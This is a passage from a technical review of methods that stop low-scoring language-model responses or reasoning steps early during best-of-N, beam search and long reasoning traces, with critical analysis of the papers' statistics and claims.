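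A more recent comparison suggests that large blocks are not essential. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a method that scores every step but builds each solution separately, accepts steps partly at random and takes an unweighted vote at the end. Like the separate searches of Wang and colleagues, this method prevents one overrated partial solution from displacing all the others. The paper reports higher average accuracy than both beam search and a weighted vote among independent solutions, on five sets of mathematics, science, commonsense and logic problems. The three generators tested were instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, which write fairly short solutions.

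## Stopping low-scoring responses early in best-of-N

Early rejection starts many independent responses, as in best-of-N, and stops the ones that score badly before they are complete. Unlike beam search, it doesn't replace a dropped response with another continuation of one it kept. Each remaining response is therefore a single sample from beginning to end, so continuations of one overrated beginning can't displace the others. But early rejection never resumes a response it has stopped.

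In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) wanted to match the results of best-of-N with N in the thousands while using a single graphics processor (GPU). They tested their method on open-ended instructions, which have no answer key, and scored the responses with a reward model. Reward models usually learn from pairs of complete responses, and training raises the score of whichever response a person or another language model preferred.

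### How the batch shrinks

The generator stores intermediate results for every token, so memory use grows with the number of responses and their length. In ordinary best-of-N, all N responses have to fit in memory at full length, which leaves most of the memory empty at the start. Speculative rejection begins with far more responses than could fit at full length. When memory runs short, the reward model scores every response so far, and the procedure stops the lowest-scoring fraction α. The generator continues the rest until memory runs short again. Speculative rejection returns the finished response with the highest score.

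Suppose the memory holds 102,400 tokens, every response runs to 1,000 tokens, and α is 0.5. A batch of 1,024 then shrinks as follows.

| Tokens per response | Responses in memory | Stopped | Continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,024 | 512 | 512 |
| 200 | 512 | 256 | 256 |
| 400 | 256 | 128 | 128 |
| 800 | 128 | 64 | 64 |
| 1,000 | 64 | – | all finished |

The generator writes 268,800 tokens, about a quarter as many as best-of-1,024 would need. Ordinary best-of-N could finish only 102 responses in the same memory. If the reward model rereads each response from the beginning at every cut, it reads 473,600 tokens, more than the generator writes, although reading is faster than writing.

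The response with the best final score survives only if it is in the top half of the remaining responses at 100, 200, 400 and 800 tokens. This is a fairly lenient test for an exceptional response. Suppose scores at 100 tokens and final scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5. The best of 1,024 final scores is about 3.25 standard deviations above the mean, so that response averages about 1.6 above the mean at 100 tokens and survives the first cut 97% of the time. If the procedure cut straight to 64 responses at 100 tokens, it would survive only 54% of the time. Halving repeatedly bases most of the decision on later scores, which are more accurate.

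With a larger α, each early cut removes more of the batch. With α = 0.8, the same batch goes through two cuts, at 100 and 500 tokens, and the winner survives the first cut 82% of the time. With α = 0.2, there are eleven cuts, and the winner almost always survives the first. Sun and colleagues found that a lower α gave higher final scores but took slightly longer, because the reward model runs more often and the batch stays larger. Since α is a fraction of the batch, the cutoff adjusts to each prompt, and unlike a fixed threshold, the method doesn't need calibrated scores.

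The savings also depend on response length. If responses ended at 150 tokens, the method would make only one cut, saving 17% of the tokens, and ordinary best-of-N could already fit 682 responses in memory. The method helped Llama-3-8B-Instruct less than it helped two base models, which Sun and colleagues attribute partly to Llama-3-8B-Instruct's shorter responses.

### Does the highest-scoring response survive?

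The method relies on a relation between early and final scores. To illustrate this relation, Sun and colleagues generated 1,000 responses to one prompt with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored each after 256 tokens and again at the end. The response with the highest final score went from 2.92 at 256 tokens to 8.19 at the end, while a much worse one went from −1.88 to −0.50.

Stopping every response that scored below 2.92 at 256 tokens would have kept the winner and saved about 85.5% of the tokens. But that threshold is the winner's own early score, which nobody can identify until all the responses are finished. The saving is also surprisingly large, since each stopped response has already used 256 tokens. If all the responses were equally long, each would need nearly 1,800 tokens for the saving to be that large. If they were shorter, the figure may count only the tokens after the 256th.

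The main experiments used 100 random prompts from AlpacaFarm, a collection of open-ended instructions. One GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory could run best-of-120. With Llama-3-8B as the generator and a reward model based on Mistral 7B, speculative rejection on one GPU reached scores that best-of-N reached only with 16 to 32 GPUs (N between 1,920 and 3,840). The advantage varied between pairs of models. Sun and colleagues ran speculative rejection on an optimized system and best-of-N on a standard software library, so part of the difference in computing time may come from the software.

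They also had GPT-4-Turbo compare the responses with those from best-of-120. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won with α = 0.5 and ArmoRM, another reward model, as the scorer.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-480 | 61.3 | 58.9 | 50.5 |
| Best-of-1,920 | 75.2 | 60.6 | 51.9 |
| Best-of-3,840 | 76.1 | 59.2 | 53.4 |
| Speculative rejection | 69.4 | 73.6 | 55.5 |

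With 100 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, and the paper reports no error bars. The result for Llama-3-8B is still odd. Doubling N from 1,920 to 3,840 did not improve best-of-N's win rate, yet speculative rejection's was 14 points higher. If speculative rejection only imitated best-of-N with a large N, its win rate should have levelled off too. A preference for longer responses doesn't explain the gap, which grows to 20 points after correcting for length. Perhaps the early cuts favour responses that begin well, which GPT-4-Turbo may rate more highly than the reward model does. Chance or differences between the two software systems could also have contributed.

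In another experiment, Sun and colleagues replaced the reward model with the average log-probability of the response's tokens. The early score is then part of the final one, since the first half of a response contributes half of its average. Speculative rejection's perplexity (a measure that falls as the average log-probability rises) averaged 1.55 across the three generators, compared with 1.70 for best-of-3,840.

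### Scoring an unfinished response

Reward models have no such built-in link between early and final scores. In an appendix, Sun and colleagues measured how the two were related for 100 prompts, using Pearson's correlation and Kendall's tau (the share of response pairs in the same order at both times minus the share in the opposite order). They compared responses to the same prompt, as the method does, and found positive correlations.

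*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) scored responses to 50 prompts after successive blocks of tokens. Kendall's tau between these scores and the final scores rose from 0.42 after the first block to 0.84 after the third, so the share of pairs already in their final order rose from about 71% to 92%. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 between scores at 100 tokens and at the end. Some of those responses were shorter than 100 tokens, so their two scores were identical, which raised the correlation. Differences between prompts may also have raised it, since the calculation seems to combine responses to many prompts.

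*TreeBoN* (2024) objects to stopping responses early because reward models are trained on complete responses and score unfinished ones erratically, so a response with a low early score can still end with a high one. The paper supports this with two examples of scores that jump from sentence to sentence, which show that the error occurs but not how often.

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, studied the problem on a larger scale. He trained seven reward models of different sizes in the usual way and measured how often they scored the preferred response in a pair higher. They did so for 84% to 94% of pairs when scoring complete responses, but for only 48% to 60%, close to chance, when scoring just the first half of each response.

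Speculative rejection could hardly have worked if early scores were always that poor. The results may differ partly because the two experiments obtained the scores differently. Nikulkov read the reward model's output at a token in the middle of a response, but training uses only the output at the end. Presenting the fragment to the model as a complete response may produce a more useful score. The tests also measure different things, since an early score can predict the reward model's final score without predicting which response people prefer.

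Nikulkov's remedy adds two terms to the training loss. One penalizes the squared difference between the score at each token and the final score, and the other penalizes jumps in score between neighbouring tokens. The best possible early score is then the average final score over all continuations, just as a value model's best score is the success rate. Accuracy on half-responses rose to 89% for the largest model, with no loss on complete ones, but only to 58% for one of the smallest. Sun and colleagues had suggested using such a value function to improve speculative rejection, but Nikulkov did not test the combination.

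Stopping the responses with the lowest average final score can stop the one that might have scored highest, even if the averages are exact. Suppose one unfinished response will certainly end with a score of 5, and another will end with 12 a quarter of the time and with 1 otherwise. Their averages are 5 and 3.75, so a cut by average score stops the second, although it is the only one that could reach 12. This problem disappears if the final score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, because the average is then the probability of success.

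Sun and colleagues also expect the correlation between early and final scores to vary from prompt to prompt. If so, a system could stop responses more aggressively on some prompts than on others, but they left choosing α for each prompt to future work.

### Keeping the winner and keeping a correct answer

Speculative rejection can make two errors on a problem with a checkable answer. It can stop the response that the reward model would have scored highest once complete, or it can stop correct responses. The experiments on open-ended instructions test only for the first error. If the highest-scoring response is wrong, stopping it does no harm and may allow a correct one to be selected.

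If the scores at each cut were pure noise, the winner would survive all four cuts in the example one time in sixteen. There may be many correct responses, and the chance that at least one survives depends on how many there were. The next table gives the chance that at least one survivor is correct when each response is correct with probability p, independently of the others. We assume that each cut keeps a given share of the correct responses, which would be half if the scores were pure noise.

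| p | At least one correct at the start | Each cut keeps 70% | Each cut keeps 50% | Each cut keeps 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 96% | 34% |
| 0.005 | 99% | 71% | 27% | 4% |
| 0.001 | 64% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

At p = 0.05, the batch starts with about 51 correct responses, and even uninformative scores rarely eliminate them all. Scores do serious harm only if they tend to be lower for correct responses. At p = 0.005, the batch starts with about five, and the procedure often loses them all even when its scores are somewhat informative. A large initial batch would help most on these hard problems, because a small one may contain no correct response. *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes a more extreme method, which chooses one response early without a reward model and stops the other N − 1. Having many correct responses in the batch then helps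 only if the method chooses one of them.

A surviving correct response must also win the final comparison. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, point out that best-of-N succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct response beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. As with the candidates in a beam, normally distributed scores that are more spread out among the wrong responses eventually make selection worse as N grows. For means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w, where c stands for correct and w for wrong, Yano and colleagues estimate that wrong responses catch up at about

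N* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

With a difference in means of 1 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.3, this gives 259. The formula only roughly approximates the highest score in a sample. The expected highest scores cross at about 1,400 correct and 1,400 wrong responses, so the estimate can be off by a factor of ten. Still, the result is a reason for caution about speculative rejection, which is meant to make a much larger N practical. With such a reward model, accuracy would still decline as N grows, even if the method always kept the highest-scoring response.

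### Tests on mathematics

Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, had already tested a similar idea on mathematics. They trained a reward model on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, with an extra training term that made the model's internal activity partway through a correct solution resemble its activity later in that solution. They scored a partial solution from −1 to 1 by how closely the model's activity on it matched the average activity at the end of correct training solutions. For each problem in GSM8K and MATH, they took 50 solutions, discarded any whose score fell below zero at some point, and chose the most common answer among the rest.

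| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the vote, all 50 solutions | 84.8% | 55.6% |
| Accuracy of the vote, after filtering | 86.0% | 59.6% |
| Correct among all solutions | 74.9% | 40.2% |
| Correct among those kept | 84.0% | 52.0% |
| Solutions discarded | 35.9% | 65.6% |
| Tokens saved by stopping at the first negative score | 25.5% | 55.6% |

These figures imply that the filter discarded many correct solutions. Of every 100 solutions to MATH problems, about 40 were correct at first, and only 18 of those remained. The filter dropped about 55% of the correct solutions and 72% of the incorrect ones. On GSM8K, it dropped 28% and 59%. The vote still improved, because it is right whenever the correct answer is the most common. The improvement also means that the scores partly distinguish between solutions to the same problem, not just between easy and hard problems. Nath and colleagues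 applied the filter to solutions that were already complete, so the token savings are calculated and leave out the compute used for scoring.

Pu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Regenerative Decoding*, tested speculative rejection on MATH500 as a baseline for their own method. They object that speculative rejection discards good beginnings along with bad endings. Their method keeps the top half of the candidates, discards roughly the bottom 30%, and rewrites the endings of the rest, starting where the score first drops.

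One of their variants kept the top half of the candidates and discarded the rest, leaving none to rewrite, which makes it equivalent to speculative rejection with α = 0.5. With ten solutions per problem from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this variant got 54.0% right and wrote 1,973 tokens per problem, while the version with rewriting got 54.4% right and wrote 2,166 tokens. Losing the good beginnings of discarded solutions therefore lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. Accuracy fell much further, to 46.7%, when the method kept only the top fifth, even though it still rewrote the next 30%. In the experiments of Park and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model got 46.6% with one attempt per problem, so harsh selection may have cancelled most of the benefit of having ten solutions.

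Pu and colleagues also compared the highest scores that the two methods reached on 50 problems, using a smaller generator, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct. Rewriting scored higher on 23 problems and rejection alone on 9. Rejection alone therefore often missed a response that the reward model would have scored higher, but the accuracy figures for Llama suggest that it rarely missed a correct answer that rewriting would have found. This comparison is rough because the two results come from different generators.

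These batches were also far smaller than the ones speculative rejection was meant for. The solutions had a limit of 500 tokens, and the procedure rejected half of the remaining solutions every 100 tokens. A batch of ten therefore shrinks to one or two before the longest solutions are complete, so the final choice depends almost entirely on early scores. In a batch of 1,024, four cuts would still leave 64 complete solutions for the final comparison.

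## Rejecting candidates before a reasoning step is finished

Speculative rejection saves computation by stopping some responses before they are finished. Step-level beam search wastes computation by completing a step for every candidate and then deleting most of them. In *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025) similarly delete weak candidates before their step is complete. They rely on the hypothesis that a PRM's score for the beginning of a step predicts its score for the whole step.

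### Scoring the first tokens of a step

Cheshmi and colleagues write N, rather than K, for the number of candidates per step. The generator writes only the first τ tokens of each candidate's step. The PRM scores these fragments, and the search keeps the N/M with the highest scores. The generator completes those steps and starts M new ones from each, which gives N fragments again. With N = 64 and M = 4, the generator writes 64 fragments, completes 16, and starts four new fragments from each completed step.

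The search does not select among candidates when a step is complete. The PRM receives the rest of the step only at the next cut, as part of a longer partial solution. By then, a survivor that made an error after its first τ tokens has four children among the 64 candidates.

In the rectangle problem, two candidates might both begin with "The perimeter is 20, so the two sides add up to", and then one continues with 10 and the other with 20. If the cut comes before that number, the fragments are identical and the PRM gives them the same score, which provides no basis for choosing between them. Ordinary beam search would score both lines with the number included.

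If every step has L tokens, ordinary beam search writes NL tokens per step, and early rejection writes

Nτ + (N/M)(L − τ).

For N = 64, M = 4, L = 200 and τ = 64, the generator writes 6,272 tokens instead of 12,800. However short the fragments are, the number of tokens can't fall by more than a factor of M, because the generator still has to complete one candidate in every M. As in speculative rejection, the generator can also write more candidates in parallel while they are short.

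Cheshmi and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of two small generators, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. The two PRMs were the 7-billion-parameter *Math-Shepherd* model and Skywork-PRM-1.5B. The problems came from MATH500, AIME 2024 and SAT-MATH, a set of questions from the American college admission test. They varied N from 4 to 64, set M to 4 and used fragments of 32, 64 and 128 tokens. They report that early rejection reduced arithmetic operations by a factor of 1.4 to 9 with the larger PRM and 1.5 to 4 with the smaller one, with no loss of accuracy.

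### The guarantee and its premises

They also derive an upper bound on the probability of rejecting the best candidate. Let P be a candidate's score after τ tokens and F its score at the end of the step. The best candidate is the one with the highest F. The derivation starts from the relation

F = g(P) + η,

where g is an increasing function and η is random noise with mean zero. It assumes that the noise is independent between candidates and sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, which means roughly that large deviations are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. It also assumes that the expected early scores put the candidates in the same order as the expected final scores. Finally, the best candidate's expected early score must be higher than every other candidate's, and Δ is the smallest of these gaps.

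Take a single rival. Its early score is lower than the best candidate's by at least Δ on average, and two independent errors of size σ combine to one of size σ√2. The rival therefore comes out ahead with probability at most exp(−Δ²/4σ²). Adding this up over all N − 1 rivals gives

Pr(best candidate rejected) ≤ (N − 1) exp(−Δ²/4σ²).

For N = 64, the right-hand side is above 1, and so places no useful limit on the risk, until Δ exceeds about 4.1σ. Limiting the risk to 1% takes a gap of about 5.9σ. PRM scores lie between 0 and 1. If the best candidate's expected early score is 0.90 and its closest rival's is 0.85, σ would have to be below 0.009 to limit the risk to 1%. The gap is likely to be smaller than 0.05 in many cases, since many of the 64 candidates will be near-copies of each other.

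However, the bound is pessimistic because it counts every case in which even one rival gets ahead. With 16 places, the search loses the best candidate only if at least 16 rivals get ahead. By Markov's inequality, the bound is still valid when divided by 16, which lowers the required gaps to 2.3σ and 4.9σ. The true risk can be even lower. If all 63 rivals are exactly 3σ below the best candidate and the errors are normal, the search loses the best candidate only about 1% of the time.

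More seriously, the premises don't support the last step of the proof. The noise η describes how far the final score departs from the early score's prediction. But the proof applies its tail bound to the early scores, so it needs a limit on the noise in P.

It is also unclear what would make P random, since a PRM normally gives the same fragment the same score. If the randomness comes from the generator's sampling, all candidates that continue the same parent are drawn from the same distribution, so they have the same expected score and the gap between them is zero. At the first step, this applies to all N candidates. The bound makes more sense if each fragment has a true quality that the PRM measures with random error. But if the PRM consistently overrates the beginning of a plausible but mistaken line of reasoning, the expected early scores are in the wrong order, and the guarantee doesn't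 apply.

Training does little to ensure that a reward model ranks candidates correctly in the middle of a step. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model trained only on preferences between complete responses may give arbitrary scores to partial ones. PRMs learn from labels at the ends of steps, so the accuracy of a score taken 32 tokens into a step depends on how well they generalize to unfinished steps.

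The paper's abstract claims that the risk decreases exponentially with the length of the fragment, but τ doesn't appear in the bound. The claim holds only if Δ²/σ² grows in proportion to τ. This happens if a score is the sum of independent token scores. Suppose the best candidate's tokens score δ higher on average than a rival's, and each token score has standard deviation s. After τ tokens, the gap is τδ and the noise is s√τ, so Δ²/σ² = τδ²/s² and the bound becomes

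(N − 1) exp(−τδ²/4s²),

which does decrease exponentially in τ. Errors that persist through the step prevent this. Suppose the PRM also misjudges each candidate by a constant amount per token, and this amount varies between candidates with standard deviation δ/2. Then Δ/σ never exceeds 2, however long the fragment is, and the bound for N = 64 never falls below 23.

Even a valid guarantee would only keep the search from rejecting the candidate that the PRM will score highest at the end of the current step. Cinquin and colleagues found a weak correlation between PRM scores and correct answers, which suggests that this candidate may be wrong. If the PRM would score the list of trials above the equation at the end of the line, a more reliable early score makes the search more likely to drop the equation.

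### How well a fragment predicts the whole step

To choose τ, Cheshmi and colleagues again treat a score as a sum of independent token scores, each with variance s². P is the sum over the first τ tokens and F the sum over all L. The first τ tokens are the only ones they share, so their covariance is τs². Their standard deviations are s√τ and s√L, and the correlation is

ρ = τs² / (s√τ × s√L) = √(τ/L).

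The correlation would therefore reach 0.8 only after 64% of the step. This calculation assumes that every candidate has the same expected score, so all the variation comes from noise. The guarantee, however, requires the best candidate to have a higher expected score than the others. If expected scores differ, the correlation is higher than √(τ/L), because good candidates tend to score well in both parts of the step.

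Cheshmi and colleagues measured the correlation for fragments of 8 to 512 tokens. It was about 0.78 at 32 tokens and above 0.9 at 64, and then levelled off. They write that the measurements follow the formula, but under the formula, doubling the fragment length τ should multiply the correlation by 1.41, which would raise 0.78 to about 1.1, and a correlation can't exceed 1. A correlation of 0.78 at 32 tokens would also mean that a step has about 53 tokens, so a 64-token fragment would already contain the whole step. If steps are often that short, many of the "early" scores at 64 tokens are final scores, which would raise the correlation.

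Another of their measurements avoids this problem by scoring each step at its halfway point. A straight line fitted to these scores explained 72% of the variance in full-step scores for the *Math-Shepherd* PRM and 63% for another 7-billion-parameter PRM. These figures correspond to correlations of 0.85 and 0.79, somewhat higher than the formula's 0.71. A PRM's score for half a step therefore predicts its score for the whole step fairly well.

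A high correlation still leaves many ranking errors. If early and final scores are jointly normal, the share of pairs in the wrong order is

1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π,

which is just over 21% for ρ = 0.78 and 14% for ρ = 0.9. The paper doesn't say whether the correlations compare candidates for the same step. If they pool steps from different problems, differences in difficulty raise them, and the order within a step is less reliable than these percentages suggest.

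The harm from these errors depends on how many candidates the search keeps. Under the same normal model with ρ = 0.78, the candidate that would score highest at the end of the step survives the cut about 95% of the time when the search keeps 16 of 64, but about 64% of the time when it keeps one of four. The search runs this risk at every step.

### Accuracy with and without early rejection

The table shows percentage accuracy on MATH500 with the *Math-Shepherd* PRM. The figures in brackets are total computation, in units of 10^18 arithmetic operations.

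| Generator and N | Ordinary beam search | τ = 32 | τ = 64 | τ = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4 | 46.20 (5.0) | 39.63 (1.7) | 42.00 (1.5) | 45.46 (0.6) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 16 | 49.06 (33.2) | 44.60 (27.4) | 48.67 (23.5) | 48.74 (18.9) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 64 | 51.44 (202.3) | 47.21 (189.2) | 51.19 (184.7) | 51.34 (138.6) |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 4 | 51.67 (14.0) | 45.87 (2.4) | 53.88 (2.1) | 55.21 (1.6) |
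| Qwen2.5-3B, 16 | 54.08 (65.3) | 51.41 (56.5) | 55.60 (42.3) | 60.40 (32.5) |
| Qwen2.5-3B, 64 | 58.80 (536.1) | 55.60 (354.9) | 59.34 (263.1) | 66.13 (195.2) |

The claim that early rejection loses no accuracy is wrong for 32-token fragments. On MATH500, these fragments lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 7.7 points for both generators at all five values of N. Longer fragments also lowered accuracy for Llama. All 45 of the paper's Llama results with early rejection on MATH500 and SAT-MATH are below ordinary beam search at the same N. With 64-token fragments on MATH500, Llama lost 4.2 points at N = 4 but only 0.25 at N = 64, as one would expect if ranking errors do more harm when fewer candidates are kept.

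For Qwen, every result with 64 or 128 tokens on these two test sets is higher than with ordinary beam search. The guarantee can't explain these gains, because at best it would make early rejection choose the same candidates as ordinary beam search, giving the same accuracy. Cheshmi and colleagues suggest that rejecting weak candidates early broadens the search by making room for new ones. But ordinary beam search also keeps N/M candidates and writes M continuations of each, so early rejection makes no extra room.

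One possible explanation is that fragments of equal length are easier to compare fairly than complete steps of different lengths. Chegini and Feizi saw large gains when they scored chunks of text of equal length. Another is that noisier selection makes the search less likely to keep candidates that the PRM overrates at the end of a step, but neither explanation accounts for why only Qwen benefits.

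With Llama and the Skywork PRM on SAT-MATH, fragments of 128 tokens gave lower accuracy than fragments of 64 at every N, by 3.9 to 6.3 points, even though a longer fragment contains more of the step and should make selection more accurate. At N = 64, accuracy was 45.6% with ordinary beam search, 44.6% with 64-token fragments and 39.6% with 128-token fragments. Increasing the fragment length τ helped in most other cases, but a user can't assume that it is safe.

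The AIME results are weak evidence about accuracy. The test has 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.33 percentage points, and early rejection never differed from ordinary beam search by more than two problems. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models with 20 random seeds each and found that single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points between seeds. The one consistent pattern is that early rejection based on 32-token fragments solved one or two fewer problems than ordinary beam search in all ten comparisons.

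Cheshmi and colleagues report no error bars, seeds or number of repeated runs. Some results, such as 39.63%, may be averages over several runs, because a single run on 500 problems can give only multiples of 0.2%. If each figure came from one such run, its standard error would be about 2.2 points. The differences of less than a point in the table would then mean little individually, but Qwen's gains of 6 to 7 points would be harder to attribute to chance.

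Comparing methods at the same N also puts early rejection at a disadvantage, because it uses less computation and could use the difference to run with a larger N. For Llama on MATH500, early rejection with N = 16 and 128 tokens reaches 48.7% with 18.9 units of computation, while ordinary beam search with N = 8 reaches 48.0% with 27.5 units. Judged by accuracy for the computation used, early rejection is worthwhile even for Llama with 128 tokens, but not with 32 tokens, where it uses 92 units at N = 32 to reach 46.6%.

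### Where the savings come from

The savings vary more across settings than the paper's summary suggests. Early rejection reduced computation by a factor of only 1.07 for Llama on MATH500 with N = 64 and τ = 32, but by a factor of 14 for Qwen on SAT-MATH with the *Math-Shepherd* PRM, N = 8 and τ = 128.

Cheshmi and colleagues break down the computation for SAT-MATH with N = 32 between the generator and the PRM, and the breakdown matches their totals. The next table shows it in units of 10^18 operations.

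| Generator and PRM | Ordinary, generator | Ordinary, PRM | τ = 64, generator | τ = 64, PRM | Total reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, *Math-Shepherd* | 3.70 | 27.51 | 4.62 | 10.23 | 2.1 |
| Llama, Skywork | 19.79 | 6.06 | 5.67 | 1.96 | 3.4 |
| Qwen, *Math-Shepherd* | 13.22 | 67.19 | 7.54 | 17.27 | 3.2 |
| Qwen, Skywork | 19.22 | 8.08 | 10.89 | 5.06 | 1.7 |

With Llama as the generator and *Math-Shepherd* as the PRM, scoring takes 88% of the computation in ordinary beam search, and all of the saving from early rejection is in scoring. Llama did 25% more computation with early rejection, although the method is meant to make it write fewer tokens. In ordinary beam search, Llama also did more than five times as much computation with the Skywork PRM as with the *Math-Shepherd* PRM, at the same N and on the same problems. The searches must have differed greatly in length,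 for reasons that may have little to do with early rejection.

The effect of τ on computation is just as surprising. With steps of 200 tokens, N = 64 and M = 4, the formula gives 4,736 tokens for τ = 32 and 9,344 for τ = 128, so the longer fragments should take about twice as much computation. But for Qwen on MATH500 with N = 64, they took 45% less. A 14-fold reduction is also far more than the fourfold reduction possible with M = 4 when steps are equally long and equally numerous.

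Cheshmi and colleagues say the computation is lower because longer fragments let fewer bad candidates through. Since the number of survivors is the same for every τ, this explanation holds only if the better survivors have shorter steps or reach an answer sooner. That is plausible for Qwen, which they describe as prone to long, exploratory reasoning, but they don't report token or step counts.

In their pseudocode, a step in ordinary beam search ends at a line break. With early rejection, a fragment ends after τ tokens or at the end-of-sequence token, and the generator continues each surviving candidate until it produces that token. If the token marks the end of the whole text, as it usually does, a 128-token fragment could run over several lines, and each surviving candidate would continue to its final answer after the first cut. The two methods would then differ in how many selections they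 make as well as in when they score. This could also explain some of the differences in compute, but the pseudocode may use "end-of-sequence" loosely to mean the end of a step.

The amount of arithmetic is also only one measure of the resources a search uses. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites an argument that tree searches should be compared by the memory they need to store intermediate results, because memory is often the bottleneck. Cheshmi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure the memory needed to store the PRM's results between cuts.

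A less aggressive version of early rejection discards candidates only once. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), the generator wrote 64 beginnings for each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B chose 16, and the generator completed those without further selection. A majority vote among the 16 answers was about as accurate as a vote among all 64, and the method used less than 30% of the tokens, including those in the discarded beginnings. Each beginning contained several reasoning steps. Beginnings of only 256 tokens, still twice as long as the longest fragment Cheshmi and colleagues tested, gave worse results, probably because they contained too little reasoning for the PRM to judge.

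## Stopping long reasoning traces early

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write a long reasoning trace before giving a final answer. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open model, averages about 23,000 tokens per trace on the 2025 AIME, so stopping an average trace after 2,048 tokens saves 91% of its tokens. These traces have no clear steps, so researchers divide them at every blank line, at each "Alternatively" or after a fixed number of tokens.

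An error in a long trace may also be harmless. In the rectangle problem, a model might start by making the two sides add up to 20 and find sides of about 18.9 and 1.1. It might then check the perimeter, get 40, and go back to correct the mistake. The partial trace may therefore have a high probability of success despite the error.

### How often a bad beginning recovers

Bi, Luo and colleagues (2026) justify early pruning in *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning* by claiming that a model struggles to correct a flawed beginning and inevitably fails. But they acknowledge in the appendix that a model occasionally recovers from such a beginning by chance.

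They cite *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers. For each model, it took ten wrong traces from ten AIME 2024 problems that the model sometimes solved, kept the first 15% of each and had the model write 16 continuations. Accuracy was nearly 20 percentage points lower than when the models started from scratch. This is a large drop, but failure was far from certain. Even when the first 30% was kept, an R1-distilled Qwen-14B had an accuracy of 28.75%.

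Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, ran a larger test with an R1-distilled Qwen-1.5B on 131 MATH500 problems. The model solved 50.3% of them from scratch, 38.3% when it continued from the first 30% of a wrong trace, and 70.3% when it continued from the first 30% of a correct one.

These figures also show how much an early score could predict. For one problem, let p be the success probability of a beginning and m the average of p over all beginnings. The beginnings of correct traces have an average success probability of E[p²]/m, and those of wrong traces have (m − E[p²])/(1 − m). The difference between the two is

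Var(p) / (m(1 − m)),

which is the share of the variance in outcomes that the beginning already explains. Here it is 0.703 − 0.383, or 32%. Even a perfect scorer would leave about two-thirds of the variation between traces for the same problem unexplained at that point.

The beginning of a wrong trace may not contain an error yet, so other experiments insert one. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* took the summary at the end of a correct trace, removed the explicit statement of the answer, changed the result in the remaining text by 1 or 10, and gave the altered text to the model as its first step. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 and let the model continue.

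| What the model continued from | Generator | Correct answers | Correct without the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary with a changed result, AIME | R1-distilled Qwen-7B | 28.5% | 94.8% |
| Summary with a changed result, AIME | Qwen3-8B | 37.0% | 71.4% |
| Arithmetic mistake, GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 62.8% | 96.0% |
| Arithmetic mistake, MATH500 | Qwen3-4B | 92.7% | 98.3% |

Recovery depends on the error, the model and the model's training. A changed result at the end of an otherwise sound argument is harder to notice than a slip in simple arithmetic. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found some self-correction in every model it tested, although all except DeepSeek-R1 lost meaningful accuracy. After Kim and colleagues trained their model to continue from wrong beginnings, a wrong first 30% of a trace lowered its accuracy by 3 to 7 points,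 down from 12. A scorer trained on the old model's traces would then underrate many of the new model's.

Phan and colleagues report that when a model's own trace ends in a wrong conclusion, the final answer written after it is almost never right, with a recovery rate of at most 1.9%. This seems to support the pessimistic view, but the rate is a share of all problems. Among the traces that ended wrong, the final answer was right in 0% to 11% of cases, depending on the model and test set. The model had also failed to correct these traces at any earlier point, so they are weak evidence about a trace that has just begun.

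Some early mistakes do persist. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a geometry problem in which the model wrongly assumed that a polygon's corners lay on one circle and kept reasoning from there. Restarting the trace from just before the assumption led to the right answer. For models that write short solutions, an early score may reveal little about which samples will fail. *The First Few Tokens Are All You Need* (2025) found that these models' first steps are much alike from sample to sample and that most errors come later.

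Pruning can be reasonable even though traces with flawed beginnings don't always fail. If the budget allows only one of two traces to continue, it makes sense to stop the one with a 0.38 probability of success and keep the one with 0.70, even though the first could well have recovered.

### Scoring a trace from the model's internal activity

*Hidden States as Early Signals* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scores traces with a small network that reads the generator's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text so far inside the model. The method, STEP, treats every blank line as the end of a step and scores the trace there. The generator already produces these hidden states, so scoring adds almost no computation.

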